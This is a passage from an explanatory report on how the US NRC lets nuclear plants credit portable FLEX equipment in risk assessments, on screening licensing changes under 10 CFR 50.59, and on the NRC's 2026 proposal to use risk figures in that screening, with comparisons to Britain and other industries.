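The NRC's 1995 policy statement on risk assessment calls for assessments that are "as realistic as practicable", with appropriate supporting data open to public review (Montecalvo, 2020, *NRC’s audit results for the PWROG’s FLEX OpE data collection and analysis*). For portable equipment, the data requirement has been harder to meet than the realism requirement.

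A realistic risk estimate may give a piece of equipment credit in one part of the analysis and none in another. *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Project* (Sancaktar, Wood and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of an American plant with two reactors as it stood in 2012. The plant has a steam-driven pump that might keep feeding water to the steam generators after a total loss of electricity. The analysts gave this no credit when they calculated core damage, because the pump would probably fail and would leave the plant unstable even if it worked. In the part of the study that follows an accident through to a release of radioactive material, they gave the pump some credit in certain slow blackouts, with a 65 per cent chance of failure.

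### Why plants bought FLEX equipment

FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies", has been the test case for credit. In 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for external events worse than those in their design basis. NRC staff later told the agency's commissioners that this order supplied most of the requirements in a permanent rule, 10 CFR 50.155. Operators bought portable pumps, generators, batteries and compressors, and stored them in buildings that can withstand external hazards.

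The order changed plants' licences, so FLEX equipment is in the current licensing basis for the purpose the order gives it. The dispute is about using it for other purposes. Kichline, Xing and colleagues explain in *Use of Expert Judgment to Support Human Reliability Analysis of Implementing FLEX* (2018) that plants bought the equipment to shut down safely after extreme external events, but much of it could also help when an accident starts inside the plant and installed equipment fails. For example, a portable generator bought for a tsunami could supply power after a faulty circuit breaker disables the permanent generators. By 2018 many plants were considering such uses and taking credit for them in their risk models.

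Plants often were not required to include FLEX in those models. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, noted that many saw an advantage in including it anyway, because the models would represent the plant more accurately and show extra safety margin, which an operator could use in applications to the NRC.

Money was also at stake. In *Risk and Cost Analysis of Utilizing FLEX Equipment for O&M Cost Reduction*, Yadav, Hansen and colleagues (2018) cited a finding that 63 of 79 nuclear plants lost money in 2016. They also counted 86 shutdowns since 2010 that technical specifications had required. They proposed using a portable pump as a standby when an installed one fails, which could give the plant more time to make the repair before it has to shut down.

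Yadav and colleagues attached two conditions to this idea. Portable equipment should not replace design-basis equipment, and a plant that has borrowed a FLEX pump for maintenance needs a procedure for returning it to its original job in a blackout. The risk model also has to include the possibility that staff fail to return it in time.

### The proposals of 2015

By the end of 2015, NEI had written two white papers on crediting FLEX. One covered qualitative credit, where a plant describes the benefit without calculating it. The other offered a quick way to calculate the benefit.

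In the second paper's method, an analyst starts with a 10 per cent chance that staff fail to deploy the equipment, and doubles it if conditions are adverse. The analyst treats command and control as either working or failing, and if it fails, so does the whole strategy. The method also assumes that a single set of equipment fails 10 per cent of the time, and that two sets both fail 1 per cent of the time. For a plant with two sets in good conditions, the overall chance of failure is therefore about 11 per cent.

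In *NRR\DRA PRA Licensing Branch Comments on Industry White Papers for Crediting FLEX* (2015), the NRC staff objected that they had found no analysis or data to support the 10 per cent figure for human error. They added that deployment may take several actions, each of which can go wrong, and that the actions may depend on one another. For instance, a crew that starts late because nobody recognised the problem will have to rush everything that follows.

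The staff's more basic objection was that NEI had treated bad weather as random, and so unlikely to coincide with the need for portable equipment. The staff accepted that this might hold for accidents that start inside the plant. It fails for external events, because the storm that cuts off the power can also block the road from the storage building. Doubling the error rate might not correct for this, since delays can make a task impossible in the time available.

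The staff also rejected NEI's statement that equipment reliability "should not be a serious concern". They wanted failure rates from tests of the portable machines themselves, and an allowance for common-cause failure, in which a single fault such as contaminated fuel disables both sets. They could not tell whether anyone had counted the chance of damaging a machine while moving it.

They were less strict about two limited uses. One is a significance determination, in which the NRC grades the seriousness of an inspection finding. The other is a notice of enforcement discretion, in which the NRC agrees not to enforce a licence requirement for a short time, often to avoid shutting down a plant. For these, a single cautious figure for human error might be enough. A change to the licensing basis would need a proper human reliability analysis, failure data and probably a peer review of the revised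 model.

The distinction makes practical sense because an analyst can look up the weather on the day of a past event, and can read the forecast when granting a few days' discretion. Neither is possible for a licence change that will last for years.

NRC staff asked NEI to remove language in the qualitative paper suggesting that a plant earns credit in its risk model merely by following the industry's FLEX guidance. They also wanted equipment from off-site depots left out, and said a qualitative argument could not replace a number where NRC procedures call for one. They thought the paper relied too heavily on the time available to workers, when the complexity of the task, the quality of the procedures and how often workers train for it were arguably more important.

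### NEI 16-06 and the NRC's assessment

The two sides discussed the comments at a workshop on 16 March 2016, listed in NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2016). NEI's fuller guidance, NEI 16-06, has three tiers. The first is qualitative, the second uses a decision tree for a rough numerical estimate, and the third adds FLEX to the plant's full risk model. NRC's *Risk Informed Steering Committee Public Meeting* (2017) dates the agency's review of the first two tiers to August 2016 and its memo on the third to June 2017.

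As Yadav and colleagues summarise it, the NRC accepted in its assessment that risk models should include FLEX so that they match the plant as built and operated, but its staff had reservations about the numbers. The guidance acknowledged that existing methods could not fully quantify human error in FLEX work, and suggested using engineering judgement or figures from similar tasks. The NRC thought it gave too little detail on how to do either. The agency also wanted to review the basis for any estimate of the chance that plant staff fail to start the strategy, and asked for a way to account for maintenance mistakes that leave equipment broken before it is needed.

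The NRC would not accept the use of failure rates from permanently installed equipment for portable equipment, because the limited data suggested that the rates differed significantly. Later figures showed that this concern was reasonable.

Meanwhile NRC was adding FLEX to its own models, and by October 2017 there was little doubt that FLEX could count. That month NRC reported that including it in a pilot model of the Vogtle plant in Georgia had lowered the estimated total core damage frequency by about 25 per cent. NRC described the result as specific to Vogtle, but added that some inspection findings might be rated less serious at plants given similar credit for FLEX.

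### How small an increase is small enough?

The exact amount of credit matters most when an operator wants to change its licensing basis. The NRC's guidance on using risk estimates for this purpose is Regulatory Guide 1.174, which sorts changes by how much they add to core damage frequency:

- Below 1 in a million per year, the increase is "very small", and the NRC will normally consider the change whatever the plant's total risk.
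- Between 1 and 10 in a million per year, the increase is "small", and the NRC will consider the change if the plant's total is below 100 in a million.
- Above 10 in a million per year, it will not normally consider the change.

The guide has a second set of limits, ten times lower, for large early releases of radioactive material. Meeting these limits is not enough for approval, because other NRC reviewers also check defence in depth and safety margins. The more an argument depends on the risk model, the better the model has to be.

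Suppose that an operator wants to keep a permanent diesel generator out of service for longer repairs. Without credit for portable equipment, the change adds 4 in a million per year to core damage frequency, all of it from blackouts that a portable generator could stop. If the portable generator fails 20 per cent of the time, one-fifth of those accidents still damage the core:

4 in a million × 0.20 = 0.8 in a million per year.

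This is below the limit for a "very small" increase. If the generator fails half the time, the increase is 2 in a million and the change moves into the "small" category, where the plant's total risk matters. The threshold between the two categories is a failure probability of 25 per cent, so a reviewer would want to know whether the evidence is precise enough to distinguish 20 per cent from 30 per cent.

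The example also assumes that the generator helps in every added accident. If a quarter of the added risk comes from accidents in which it is useless, no generator can remove that 1 in a million. Adding 20 per cent of the other 3 in a million brings the total increase to 1.6 in a million. Even a perfect generator would only reduce the increase to the threshold of 1 in a million.

### Thin data on machines that seldom run

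After the 2017 assessment, the lack of failure rates remained one of two main obstacles to crediting the equipment. An owners' group for pressurised-water reactors collected test records and drafted industry-wide rates. The NRC audited the draft in spring 2020, with statisticians from Idaho National Laboratory.

NRC's *Regulatory Audit Summary* (2020) lists several ways the draft might have made the equipment look better than it was. The draft did not explicitly define a failure. It counted some failed starts as successes because workers could have used charging cables, although it was uncertain whether any procedure required the cables to be kept with the generator. A single start might count twice if it satisfied both a monthly and an annual test. Some machines had probably run without a full electrical or pumping load, which can hide faults in their cooling and control systems. The draft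 also left out common-cause failure and the time machines spend out of service.

There was so little experience with some types of equipment that the group started with the failure rates of permanent equipment and adjusted them by engineering judgement. Montecalvo counted 11 of the 32 figures as produced this way, although they covered only about 9 per cent of the machines.

Even so, the draft's failure estimates were much higher for portable equipment than for its permanent counterparts. Portable diesel generators were about three times as likely to fail to start and five times as likely to fail while running. For one type of motor-driven pump, the running failure rate was 80 times higher.

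*FLEX Equipment Reliability Data*, by Linthicum and Powell, gives revised results from 99 plants, which had recorded 794 events up to roughly 2019. The analysts combined types of equipment after the audit because the data were sparse. In the revised results, a portable diesel generator fails to start 4.35 per cent of the time and, once started, fails within 24 hours about 25 per cent of the time. The 24-hour figure is about 37 per cent for diesel-driven pumps and 68 per cent for air compressors.

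These figures are less certain than they look, because FLEX equipment rarely runs for more than an hour in a test. The 24-hour figure for a generator is in effect an hourly rate of about 1 per cent multiplied by 24. Where a plant had not reported running times, the analysts assumed half an hour or an hour per test.

The statistical method can also produce a high failure rate from a short record. The default method adds half a failure to the number observed and divides by the hours of running. If a type of machine had run for 50 hours without failing, its estimated rate would be 0.5 ÷ 50, or 1 per cent an hour, which is 24 per cent over a day. Linthicum and Powell attribute the high running failure rates to a small number of failures over very few hours, and hope the rates will fall as plants collect more data and fix early defects. Longer tests are needed to find out whether they are right.

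The industry's figures would change the result for the invented generator. Combining the industry's rates for failure to start and failure to run gives a total chance of failure of about 28 per cent, so the proposed change would add 1.1 in a million per year, which is already above the threshold. Using NEI's original 10 per cent for human error as well raises the total chance of failure to 35 per cent and the increase to 1.4 in a million.

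If a second generator were added, the two failed independently, and staff had time to switch between them, the chance of failure, including human error, would drop to about 17 per cent and the increase in risk to 0.7 in a million. If every fault disabled both generators, the increase would return to 1.4 in a million. The outcome of the application could therefore depend on common-cause failure, which the 2020 draft did not analyse.

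### Moving it, connecting it and deciding to use it

A permanent generator normally starts by itself, but somebody has to tow a portable one into place, connect it and control it by hand. Risk analysts had few records of people doing this in an emergency. Kichline and colleagues describe how the NRC convened six experts in human reliability, FLEX and plant maintenance. The NRC asked them to identify what makes these actions more or less likely to succeed, and to assign probabilities to a few typical strategies, both for the accidents that FLEX was meant for and for others.

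In slides from a 2017 meeting, which NRC has posted, EPRI judged that adapted versions of existing methods were adequate for many needs and reported that several utilities had already applied them. It thought that harder cases, such as external flooding, needed more research. That gap matters because flooding is among the hazards that led plants to buy the equipment.

Staff also have to decide to use FLEX. At the plant that Sancaktar and colleagues studied, the FLEX instructions take effect only after operators declare an extended loss of all alternating-current power, which may happen between the first and fourth hours. If grid power returns first, the operators make no declaration, and the analysts give no credit for FLEX. Staff must still restart the plant's systems, and in the plant's own model they have a 5.7 per cent chance of failing, mainly because the restart has so many steps. This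 failure contributes to more than a quarter of the remaining core damage frequency.

The analysts assumed that FLEX equipment could not cope with a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a break lets water escape from the reactor system. For a medium-sized break, the calculated core damage frequency is the same with FLEX as without it.

Other gaps are in plant procedures, and plants can close them. A generator that could help in a given accident deserves little credit if the procedures don't include fetching it. *Operational Guidance to Improve Industry Benefit of Alternate Equipment and Strategies* (Loesch, Sallade and Robertson, 2022) describes efforts to bring risk analysts together with operators and procedure writers so that plants can revise their procedures to reduce risk.

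### What FLEX did to one plant's risk

Sancaktar and colleagues recalculated the risk at their reference plant, counting equipment the plant had acquired since 2012. Their draft report covers accidents at one reactor at full power that begin with equipment failures, loss of grid power or flooding inside the plant. Other volumes cover earthquakes and high winds, so these results leave out most of the extreme events for which plants bought FLEX equipment.

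The recalculation added portable FLEX equipment, credit for keeping the steam-driven pump running by hand if FLEX failed, and new seals on the reactor coolant pumps, which circulate water through the core. When these pumps lose their cooling, the old seals can leak and turn a loss of power into a loss of coolant. The new seals, which are permanent parts and not portable equipment, close to stop the leak.

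The analysts used expert judgement to set the failure probabilities for FLEX and the steam-driven pump at 30 per cent each. They then varied these figures while keeping the chance of the new seals failing at 1 per cent.

| Case | FLEX fails | Steam-driven pump fails | Core damage per million reactor-years | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant as of 2012 | Not credited | Not credited | 64.7 | – |
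| New seals only | 100% | 100% | 56.8 | 12% |
| Seals, pessimistic FLEX | 50% | 50% | 32.0 | 51% |
| Seals, main FLEX case | 30% | 30% | 26.7 | 59% |
| Seals, optimistic FLEX | 10% | 30% | 24.7 | 62% |
| Seals, everything works | 0% | 0% | 23.7 | 63% |

The seals alone therefore account for 12 percentage points of the 59-point reduction. Sancaktar and colleagues do not separate the effect of FLEX from that of the steam-driven pump, but their figures allow an estimate. With the seals in place, core damage frequency rises linearly with the chance that FLEX and the pump both fail, from 23.7 per million reactor-years when that chance is zero to 56.8 when it is 100 per cent. FLEX without the pump would fail 30 per cent of the time, giving a frequency of about 33.6, which is 48 per cent lower than in 2012. Crediting the pump as well lowers it to 26.7.

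This split depends on the order of counting. The pump looks less important than FLEX because it is counted second, and it would look just as important if it were counted first. The study also has no case with FLEX and the old seals, so it cannot show how much FLEX would have achieved without the new ones.

The benefit also varied by type of accident and type of harm. The risk of core damage from a loss of the plant's service water fell by 83 per cent, mostly because of the seals. The risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles fell by 63 per cent, but the risk of early death near the site fell by only 6 per cent. Early deaths would come mainly from accidents in which coolant escapes through a connected system, where neither FLEX nor the seals generally help. The risks of fatal cancer and early death were already well below the NRC's safety goals.

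Sancaktar and colleagues concluded that a more rigorous estimate of the FLEX failure probability would have very little value for their project. That is fair on their numbers, since raising both failure probabilities from 30 to 50 per cent still leaves a 51 per cent reduction. The conclusion does not apply to licensing, because a rough estimate that is good enough to describe a plant can be too weak to justify changing its licence. For the invented generator, the difference between 20 and 50 per cent determines whether the change counts as "very small".

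Accordingly, Sancaktar and colleagues state that their report will not be the basis for any regulatory decision about the reference plant, and that the study's use of a method does not endorse it for regulatory purposes. *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues, 2025), a companion volume on reactors at low power or shut down, repeats the second warning and describes the FLEX results as a sensitivity analysis. Its version of the first warning is weaker, because it rules out only using the reports as the "sole basis" for a decision.

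## When does a new mitigation need the regulator's approval?

An American nuclear operator needs the NRC's approval for a new mitigation if it requires a change to the technical specifications or meets any of the eight criteria in 10 CFR 50.59. Otherwise the operator may proceed without it. Most of the criteria describe ways a change could make the plant less safe, but a mitigation that makes the plant safer overall can still meet one.

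Approval takes the form of a licence amendment, which members of the public can contest. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* describes hearing rules that the NRC published on 3 November 2026. Under these rules, contested amendments generally belong to a group of proceedings that usually run on a 12-month schedule. Operators therefore have good reason to design mitigations that do not need an amendment.

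### Changes on paper

Section 50.59 covers changes to the plant and its procedures as described in the latest version of the safety analysis report. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation showing that the plant will perform as intended. A design function is, roughly, a job that the equipment must do for the report's safety analysis to hold.

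The rule's definition of a change includes changes to evaluations, which matters most when an operator wants to take credit for a mitigation. Suppose the portable pump is already in its shed, and the operator rewrites the flood analysis in its safety analysis report to count it. This is a change because the evaluation is different, even though the plant is the same. NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that introduced the rule's present wording, explains that the agency wrote the definitions to make explicit that operators must evaluate changes to analyses as well as changes to hardware.

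Procedures get similar treatment. For example, the safety analysis report may assume that a worker opens a certain valve within ten minutes. If the operator writes a new procedure that allows twenty minutes, it has changed something the report describes, even though the valve is the same.

An operator first checks whether the proposal would require new technical specifications. If it would, the operator must apply for an amendment. If another regulation has more specific criteria for that kind of change, the operator follows those instead. If the proposal does not affect a design function, its method of control or an evaluation, the operator can proceed without further review. A stronger lock on the pump shed would probably qualify.

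Many operators asked for such a filter during the 1999 rulemaking. The NRC had proposed to treat any addition to the plant as a change, and the operators worried that even trivial additions would need a full evaluation. The final definition covers an addition only if it affects one of the three things on the list.

### The eight criteria, applied to a pump

A proposal that is not screened out must be evaluated against the eight criteria, and meeting any one of them requires an amendment. The rule has no provision for offsetting a small harm under one criterion with a large benefit under another.

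Suppose the operator of the invented plant wants to make its portable flood pump quicker to use. The plant's two main cooling pumps feed separate pipes. Engineers would connect the two pipes with a third that has a hose connection in the middle and a valve on each side, so that the portable pump could feed either pipe or both. The operator would also revise the flood analysis in its safety analysis report to count the portable pump. Neither change requires new technical specifications.

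| The operator needs an amendment if the change would… | Result for the pump |
|---|---|
| 1. Make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent | Not met. The new pipe adds a few welds that could break, but the plant already has hundreds. |
| 2. Make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely | Not met. A valve might leak slightly, but the main pumps have flow to spare. |
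| 3. Make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse | Not met. The radiation dose after a pipe break is the same as before. |
| 4. Make the consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally worse | Not met. The dose after a main pump fails is also the same. |
| 5. Make a new type of accident possible | Not met. A break in the new pipe is still a pipe break, which the report covers. |
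| 6. Make it possible for important safety equipment to malfunction with a new result | Met. If workers leave both valves open after a test, a break in one cooling pipe drains both. The report considers the loss of only one. |
| 7. Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in fission products | Not met. The limits for the fuel, the reactor's cooling system and the containment stay the same, and the pump cannot push the plant past them. |
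| 8. Depart from a method of evaluation in the report | Met. The report's method counts only permanently installed equipment. |

The operator can fix the problem under criterion 6 by redesigning the connection so that the hose feeds only one cooling pipe. Nothing then joins the two pipes, so an open valve can disable at most one of them, which the report already considers. The pump becomes slightly less useful in a flood, but the connection no longer needs approval.

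Criterion 8 is harder to avoid. Changing any element of a method is a departure unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same", meaning at least as pessimistic as before or nearly identical. Counting the pump cuts the calculated frequency of a release to a tenth, so the new result is neither conservative nor essentially the same. The operator might argue that the list of available equipment is an input to the method rather than an element of it. Whether that argument works may depend on how the report was worded decades ago.

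The operator could therefore install the redesigned connection, train its workers and use the pump in a real flood without the NRC's approval. It would need an amendment before counting the pump in the flood analysis. The plant would become safer as soon as the connection was ready, but its official flood risk would not change until the NRC approved the new analysis.

In 1999 the NRC also accepted that an operator may install and test some equipment before the agency has approved its use. This applies only if the installation and tests do not themselves need approval, and the operator bears the risk that the NRC will refuse to approve the equipment's use. This matters for large projects, where installation can take months or years.

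### Why a better calculation can need approval

Under Criterion 8, an operator may need permission even to replace an old calculation with a more accurate one, because switching methods can hide the effect of a change. Suppose an old method predicts that the fuel would reach 1,150°C in an accident, and a newer, more realistic one predicts 1,080°C for the same plant. If the operator then makes a change that raises the temperature by 60 degrees and uses the new method, the result is 1,140°C, which looks like an improvement of ten degrees over the old figure.

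NRC staff addressed this problem in 1997 while drafting guidance on the rule. According to NRC's 2026 proposal, they concluded that comparing results from two different methods was not a valid way to decide whether a change needed approval. The operator has to use the same valid method for the plant before and after the change, which in the example would show the full increase of 60 degrees.

The 1999 wording also gives operators little freedom to switch to a method that produces less pessimistic results, unless the NRC has already approved that method for the same purpose. When the NRC licensed a plant, it may have accepted a thin safety margin because it knew that the original method overstated the danger. An operator who switches to a realistic method and then uses up the apparent extra margin removes part of the basis for that decision.

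### The records

An operator that proceeds without an amendment must write down why none of the eight criteria applies. At least every 24 months, it must also send the NRC a report that briefly describes each change and summarises its evaluation. According to the eCFR, the operator must keep records of plant changes until the licence ends, and records of procedure changes, tests and experiments for five years.

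The NRC may therefore not learn of a change for up to two years after the operator makes it. An inspector would rely mainly on the written evaluation to challenge the decision later. If the operator of the invented plant wrote only that the pump was an improvement, an inspector would have little to check, and the statement would not address any of the eight criteria.

### Interim measures

A compensatory measure is awkward to screen because the plant already differs from its safety analysis report before the operator adopts the measure. In the earlier example of the generator-room fan, the report describes a fan that starts automatically, but the thermostat has failed. If the operator had to evaluate the fault against the eight criteria, it would probably find a more than minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction. It would then need a licence amendment before it could send someone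 to switch on the fan.

The screening examines the compensatory measure and its side effects. The operator has to consider whether the worker's new task affects anything else in the report. For example, the report may assume that the same worker is free to fight fires. The operability determination and the plant's duty to repair the thermostat cover the fault itself.

A measure can fix the original problem and still need the regulator's approval. Suppose the operator proposes to prop open the door of the generator room and put a portable fan in the doorway. This might cool the room well enough, but the door may be there to keep out fire or steam. With the door open, a single broken steam pipe might disable both the generator and equipment in the corridor. If the safety analysis report does not cover that result, the operator needs approval, even if the door would be open for only a week.

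All this applies only while a repair is pending. An operator that decided to keep switching the fan on by hand indefinitely would have to evaluate that as a permanent change.

During the 1999 rulemaking, one commenter wanted the NRC to say that the rule covered only "proposed" changes and not "de facto" ones, where a plant turns out to differ from its report without anyone having proposed a change. This distinction would make sense for an equipment failure such as a broken thermostat, but it fits less well when the plant's own staff have been departing from the report for years.

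### Millstone and the 1999 rewriting

The Millstone plant in Connecticut became the best-known example of such a departure in the mid-1990s. When refuelling one of its reactors, the plant routinely moved the entire core into the storage pool, although under its licensing basis removing about a third of the core was normal practice. Freshly removed fuel gives off a lot of heat, so the pool's cooling system regularly handled a load that was treated as unusual in the analysis.

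Accounts of the 1999 rule revision often begin with Millstone, and the timing fits. The NRC's official explanation was more general, citing problems with how operators were applying the rule and doubts about whether its criteria were suitable.

The rule dates from 1962, and the NRC's predecessor revised some of the criteria in 1968. Before the 1999 rewrite, an operator needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction "may be increased". Taken literally, this covered any increase, however small, so an extra weld in the invented plant's cooling pipes would have required approval. The 1999 rule changed the threshold to "more than a minimal increase" but does not give a number for "minimal".

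The old rule also required approval if a change reduced the margin of safety defined in the basis for any technical specification. The NRC replaced this test with the current criteria on barrier limits and methods of evaluation.

The NRC also dropped the old rule's term for a change that needed approval, "unreviewed safety question", because people were confusing whether a change is safe with whether the agency has to review it. The term sounded like a finding that the change might be unsafe. The invented plant's pump shows why the two decisions need to be separate, since the pump is probably a good idea but the revised analysis still needs an amendment.

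The NRC received comments from 60 organisations and individuals. Most supported the idea of the revision, and 40 endorsed NEI's comments. A few thought a new rule was unnecessary because the NRC could endorse NEI's existing guidelines instead.

### Lower power as a mitigation at San Onofre

Operators and the public can also disagree about whether the NRC's review of a plan amounts to an amendment, as they did over the San Onofre plant in California. In January 2012 a tube leaked in one of the plant's new steam generators, which transfer heat from the reactor's water to the water that drives the turbine. Inspections found that many tubes had worn unusually fast by vibrating against each other. As a mitigation, the operator, Southern California Edison, proposed to restart one of the two reactors at 70 per cent power, which it expected to prevent the vibration.

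The NRC considered the plan without a licence amendment, as a follow-up to a letter recording what the company had agreed to do before restarting. Opponents argued that the agency was in effect changing the licence, so the public was entitled to a hearing. In May 2013 a licensing board, one of the NRC's hearing panels, agreed that the review was in effect a licence amendment proceeding.

Reducing power seems harmless and probably would have reduced the vibration, but the case for restarting depended on a new analysis of damaged equipment under conditions that the original licensing review had not considered. An amendment proceeding allows outsiders to test that sort of reasoning.

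The company announced in June 2013 that it would close the plant permanently, so the restart plan never went ahead. The ruling is therefore a weak guide to how the NRC would treat a similar plan today.

### Part 53 and Britain

The new American licensing framework, 10 CFR Part 53, has its own rule for changes, section 53.1550, which tests them against risk criteria and defence in depth. This fits the rest of the framework, since Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, describes risk assessment as central to Part 53 but largely complementary under the older rules. An operator with the hypothetical flood pump could point out that it lowers the plant's risk and adds a layer of protection.

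A new calculation could still need approval. The NRC explains that section 53.1550 restricts changes of method much as section 50.59 does. Unlike section 50.59, it also lets an operator use a revised method if an NRC-approved consensus code or standard permits it. Nobody has had to apply section 53.1550 to an actual plant, because the NRC had not issued any licences under Part 53 when it published its proposal in July 2026.

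The older rule may not suit some plants either. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* describes NRC guidance for plants that use older licensing routes but derive much of their licensing basis from a risk assessment. According to the guidance, the eight criteria may not readily apply to these plants. An operator that wants to use an alternative must prepare the necessary exemption requests and licence conditions.

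In Britain, Licence Condition 22 covers modifications to existing plant. The operator must classify each modification by its importance to safety and document why it is safe, and ONR can require its consent before the work begins or moves to a new stage. A British operator would therefore ask how much harm a badly designed flood pump or connection could cause, while an American operator asks whether the change goes beyond what the NRC has already reviewed. The two questions often lead to the same answer, but the British approach would not require regulatory approval for a change of method merely because the new method is less pessimistic.

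### The 2026 proposal to use risk figures

In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting operators use figures from a risk assessment for criteria 1 and 2 of section 50.59, which cover the frequency of accidents and the likelihood of malfunctions. Operators could continue to use engineering judgement instead, and the other six criteria would still apply. The change is part of a 553-page proposed rule on reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

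At present an operator may not use a plant's total core damage frequency to show that an increase is minimal. The NRC's reason in 1999 was that section 50.59 deals with design basis events, while the total includes rarer and more severe accidents. The agency also had less experience with risk assessments then.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the NRC, gives the numerical limits in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). A change would have to add less than 0.5 in a million per year to the frequency of core damage and less than 0.05 in a million per year to the frequency of large early releases. The plant's total would have to be below 100 in a million per year for core damage and 10 in a million per year for large early releases.

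The limit for core damage is half the threshold for a "very small" increase in Regulatory Guide 1.174. The part of the same proposal on emergency cooling is stricter. It would set the limit for changes made without prior approval at a tenth of the limit for changes that NRC reviews, which works out at 0.1 in a million for core damage. NRC says the tenfold gap is consistent with its other risk-informed programmes.

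In the earlier example of longer repairs to a permanent diesel generator, a portable generator that failed 20 per cent of the time kept the increase in risk to 0.8 in a million. Under the proposal, that increase would be too large for the operator to approve the change by itself, and the portable generator would have to fail less than 12.5 per cent of the time. However, the permitted repair time is normally in the technical specifications, so this change would need an amendment regardless of the risk.

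### What the proposal would do to credit

The proposal could let equipment outside the design basis influence whether a change needs approval. Suppose a modification makes a permanent generator somewhat more likely to fail. Criterion 2 concerns the likelihood of that failure, which a portable generator does not reduce. Under the proposed alternative, the operator would calculate the modification's effect on the risk of core damage, and the portable generator could prevent some of the accidents that the failure would otherwise cause. The increase in risk might then be small enough for the operator to proceed without approval.

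FLEX equipment could become more valuable to operators for this reason, and errors in its estimated reliability would matter more. The operator would need a risk model that fully covers the change and that the NRC has found acceptable in an earlier application. This requirement is a real safeguard, but a model accepted earlier might contain a rough reliability estimate for a portable generator that had little effect on the result then and is decisive now.

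The operator would also have to show that the plant keeps its defence in depth and safety margins. An operator that applied this condition properly could not rely on the portable generator alone to justify a much weaker permanent one.

### Arguments for and against

The NRC argues that risk assessment has matured since 1999 and can reveal weaknesses that a purely design-basis analysis would miss. The agency already uses risk figures in fire protection, maintenance and the oversight of operating plants. A numerical limit should also make decisions more consistent, since two engineers can disagree about whether an increase is "minimal". The NRC says it is reasonable to judge that a change with a very small calculated effect does not undermine the plant's original safety basis, and that reviewing fewer such changes would let staff concentrate on more important ones.

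The committee supports the change but identifies a weakness in the draft guidance. The guidance is detailed about the quality of the risk model and the permitted increases, but gives little indication of how to tell whether a plant maintains defence in depth and safety margins. It says only that the operator should document and justify how the plant does so. These decisions take a lot of judgement, which NRC staff now check when they review an amendment. Under the proposal, the operator would make them without that check.

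The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommends that the staff focus on these assessments when auditing the first changes that operators approve for themselves, and revise the guidance if necessary. The committee acknowledges concerns about the quality, uncertainties and later updates of risk models, but thinks decades of peer review at existing plants show that the industry can manage them.

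Audits need experienced staff, and the NRC may have fewer of them. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high attrition at the agency and a White House budget plan to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced" people. He was not discussing section 50.59, but judging defence in depth after the fact requires that kind of experience. However, a staff shortage is also a reason not to have staff review minor changes.

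Small increases could add up as well. A plant with a total core damage frequency of 60 in a million could make 80 changes, each adding almost 0.5 in a million, before it reached the limit of 100. An operator is unlikely to do this on purpose, and the requirement to preserve safety margins should prevent some of it. Still, the limits the committee lists would allow the plant's risk to rise gradually by two-thirds without the NRC reviewing any of the changes in advance.

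### Operators changing their own methods

The same proposal would loosen criterion 8. An operator could change certain methods of analysis without NRC approval if the agency had already approved its programme of "verification, validation and uncertainty quantification". Verification means checking that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation means comparing its results with reality. Quantifying uncertainty means estimating how far off the results could be.

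The NRC would approve the programme for each evaluation method it covers, and any new method would have to meet the programme's standards. The agency would mostly stop reviewing individual models and instead review how the operator decides whether a model is trustworthy. According to the committee, this freedom would apply to low- and medium-risk models. The effort spent checking a model would have to be proportionate to the harm an error could cause.

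The case for changing the present rule is that it discourages improvement. An operator may keep a method from the 1970s because replacing it with a more accurate one could mean paying for a long review. The NRC notes that the US Food and Drug Administration has adopted similar guidance for computer models and that the aviation industry is developing its own standard.

Approving the process would protect less against a particular bad model. It would also weaken the link between the original licence and the margins it relied on, because a more realistic method can make a plant appear to have room for further changes. A good programme would catch technical errors in the new method, but neither it nor better software can settle whether the operator should be free to use up the extra margin.

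The NRC and the committee also disagree about who would benefit. The NRC thinks the approach could be particularly useful for new types of reactor, because their operators could update their models without repeated reviews as they collect data. The committee thinks these operators might struggle to use it because they lack the operating experience and test data that established suppliers have. Both could be right if new reactors have difficulty at first and benefit later, but the committee thinks the draft guidance is aimed largely at existing plants.

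### Status of the proposal

The proposal is not yet in force. NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides from a public meeting on 5 August, asks for comments on whether the changes to section 50.59 would work for plants with digital systems.

The slides give December 2026 as the estimated date for the final rule, about two months earlier than the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timetable. In October 2026 the NRC finished a separate rule on the reuse of government test data, which it called the first major change to its reactor regulations under the executive order that also prompted this proposal. As of late November, the NRC did not appear to have issued the final changes to section 50.59. The committee has warned that the speed and breadth of the package could leave contradictions in it, and has asked the staff to look for them before making it final.

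## When do other industries let a mitigation count?

Outside nuclear power, whether a mitigation counts can depend on how it works, who has to operate it, or the stage of the assessment. American chemical plants, for example, may count a wall in their worst-case analysis but not a water spray, even if the spray would be more effective. The rules for aviation, habitat protection in the European Union and medical devices use different criteria.

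### Passive and active mitigation at chemical plants

The Risk Management Program of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covers plants that hold more than a set amount of certain toxic or flammable substances. Each plant must estimate how far beyond its boundary a release could do harm. The programme's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (2019), define passive mitigation as equipment that works without human, mechanical or other energy input, such as a concrete wall around a tank. Active mitigation, such as a motorised shut-off valve, needs such input.

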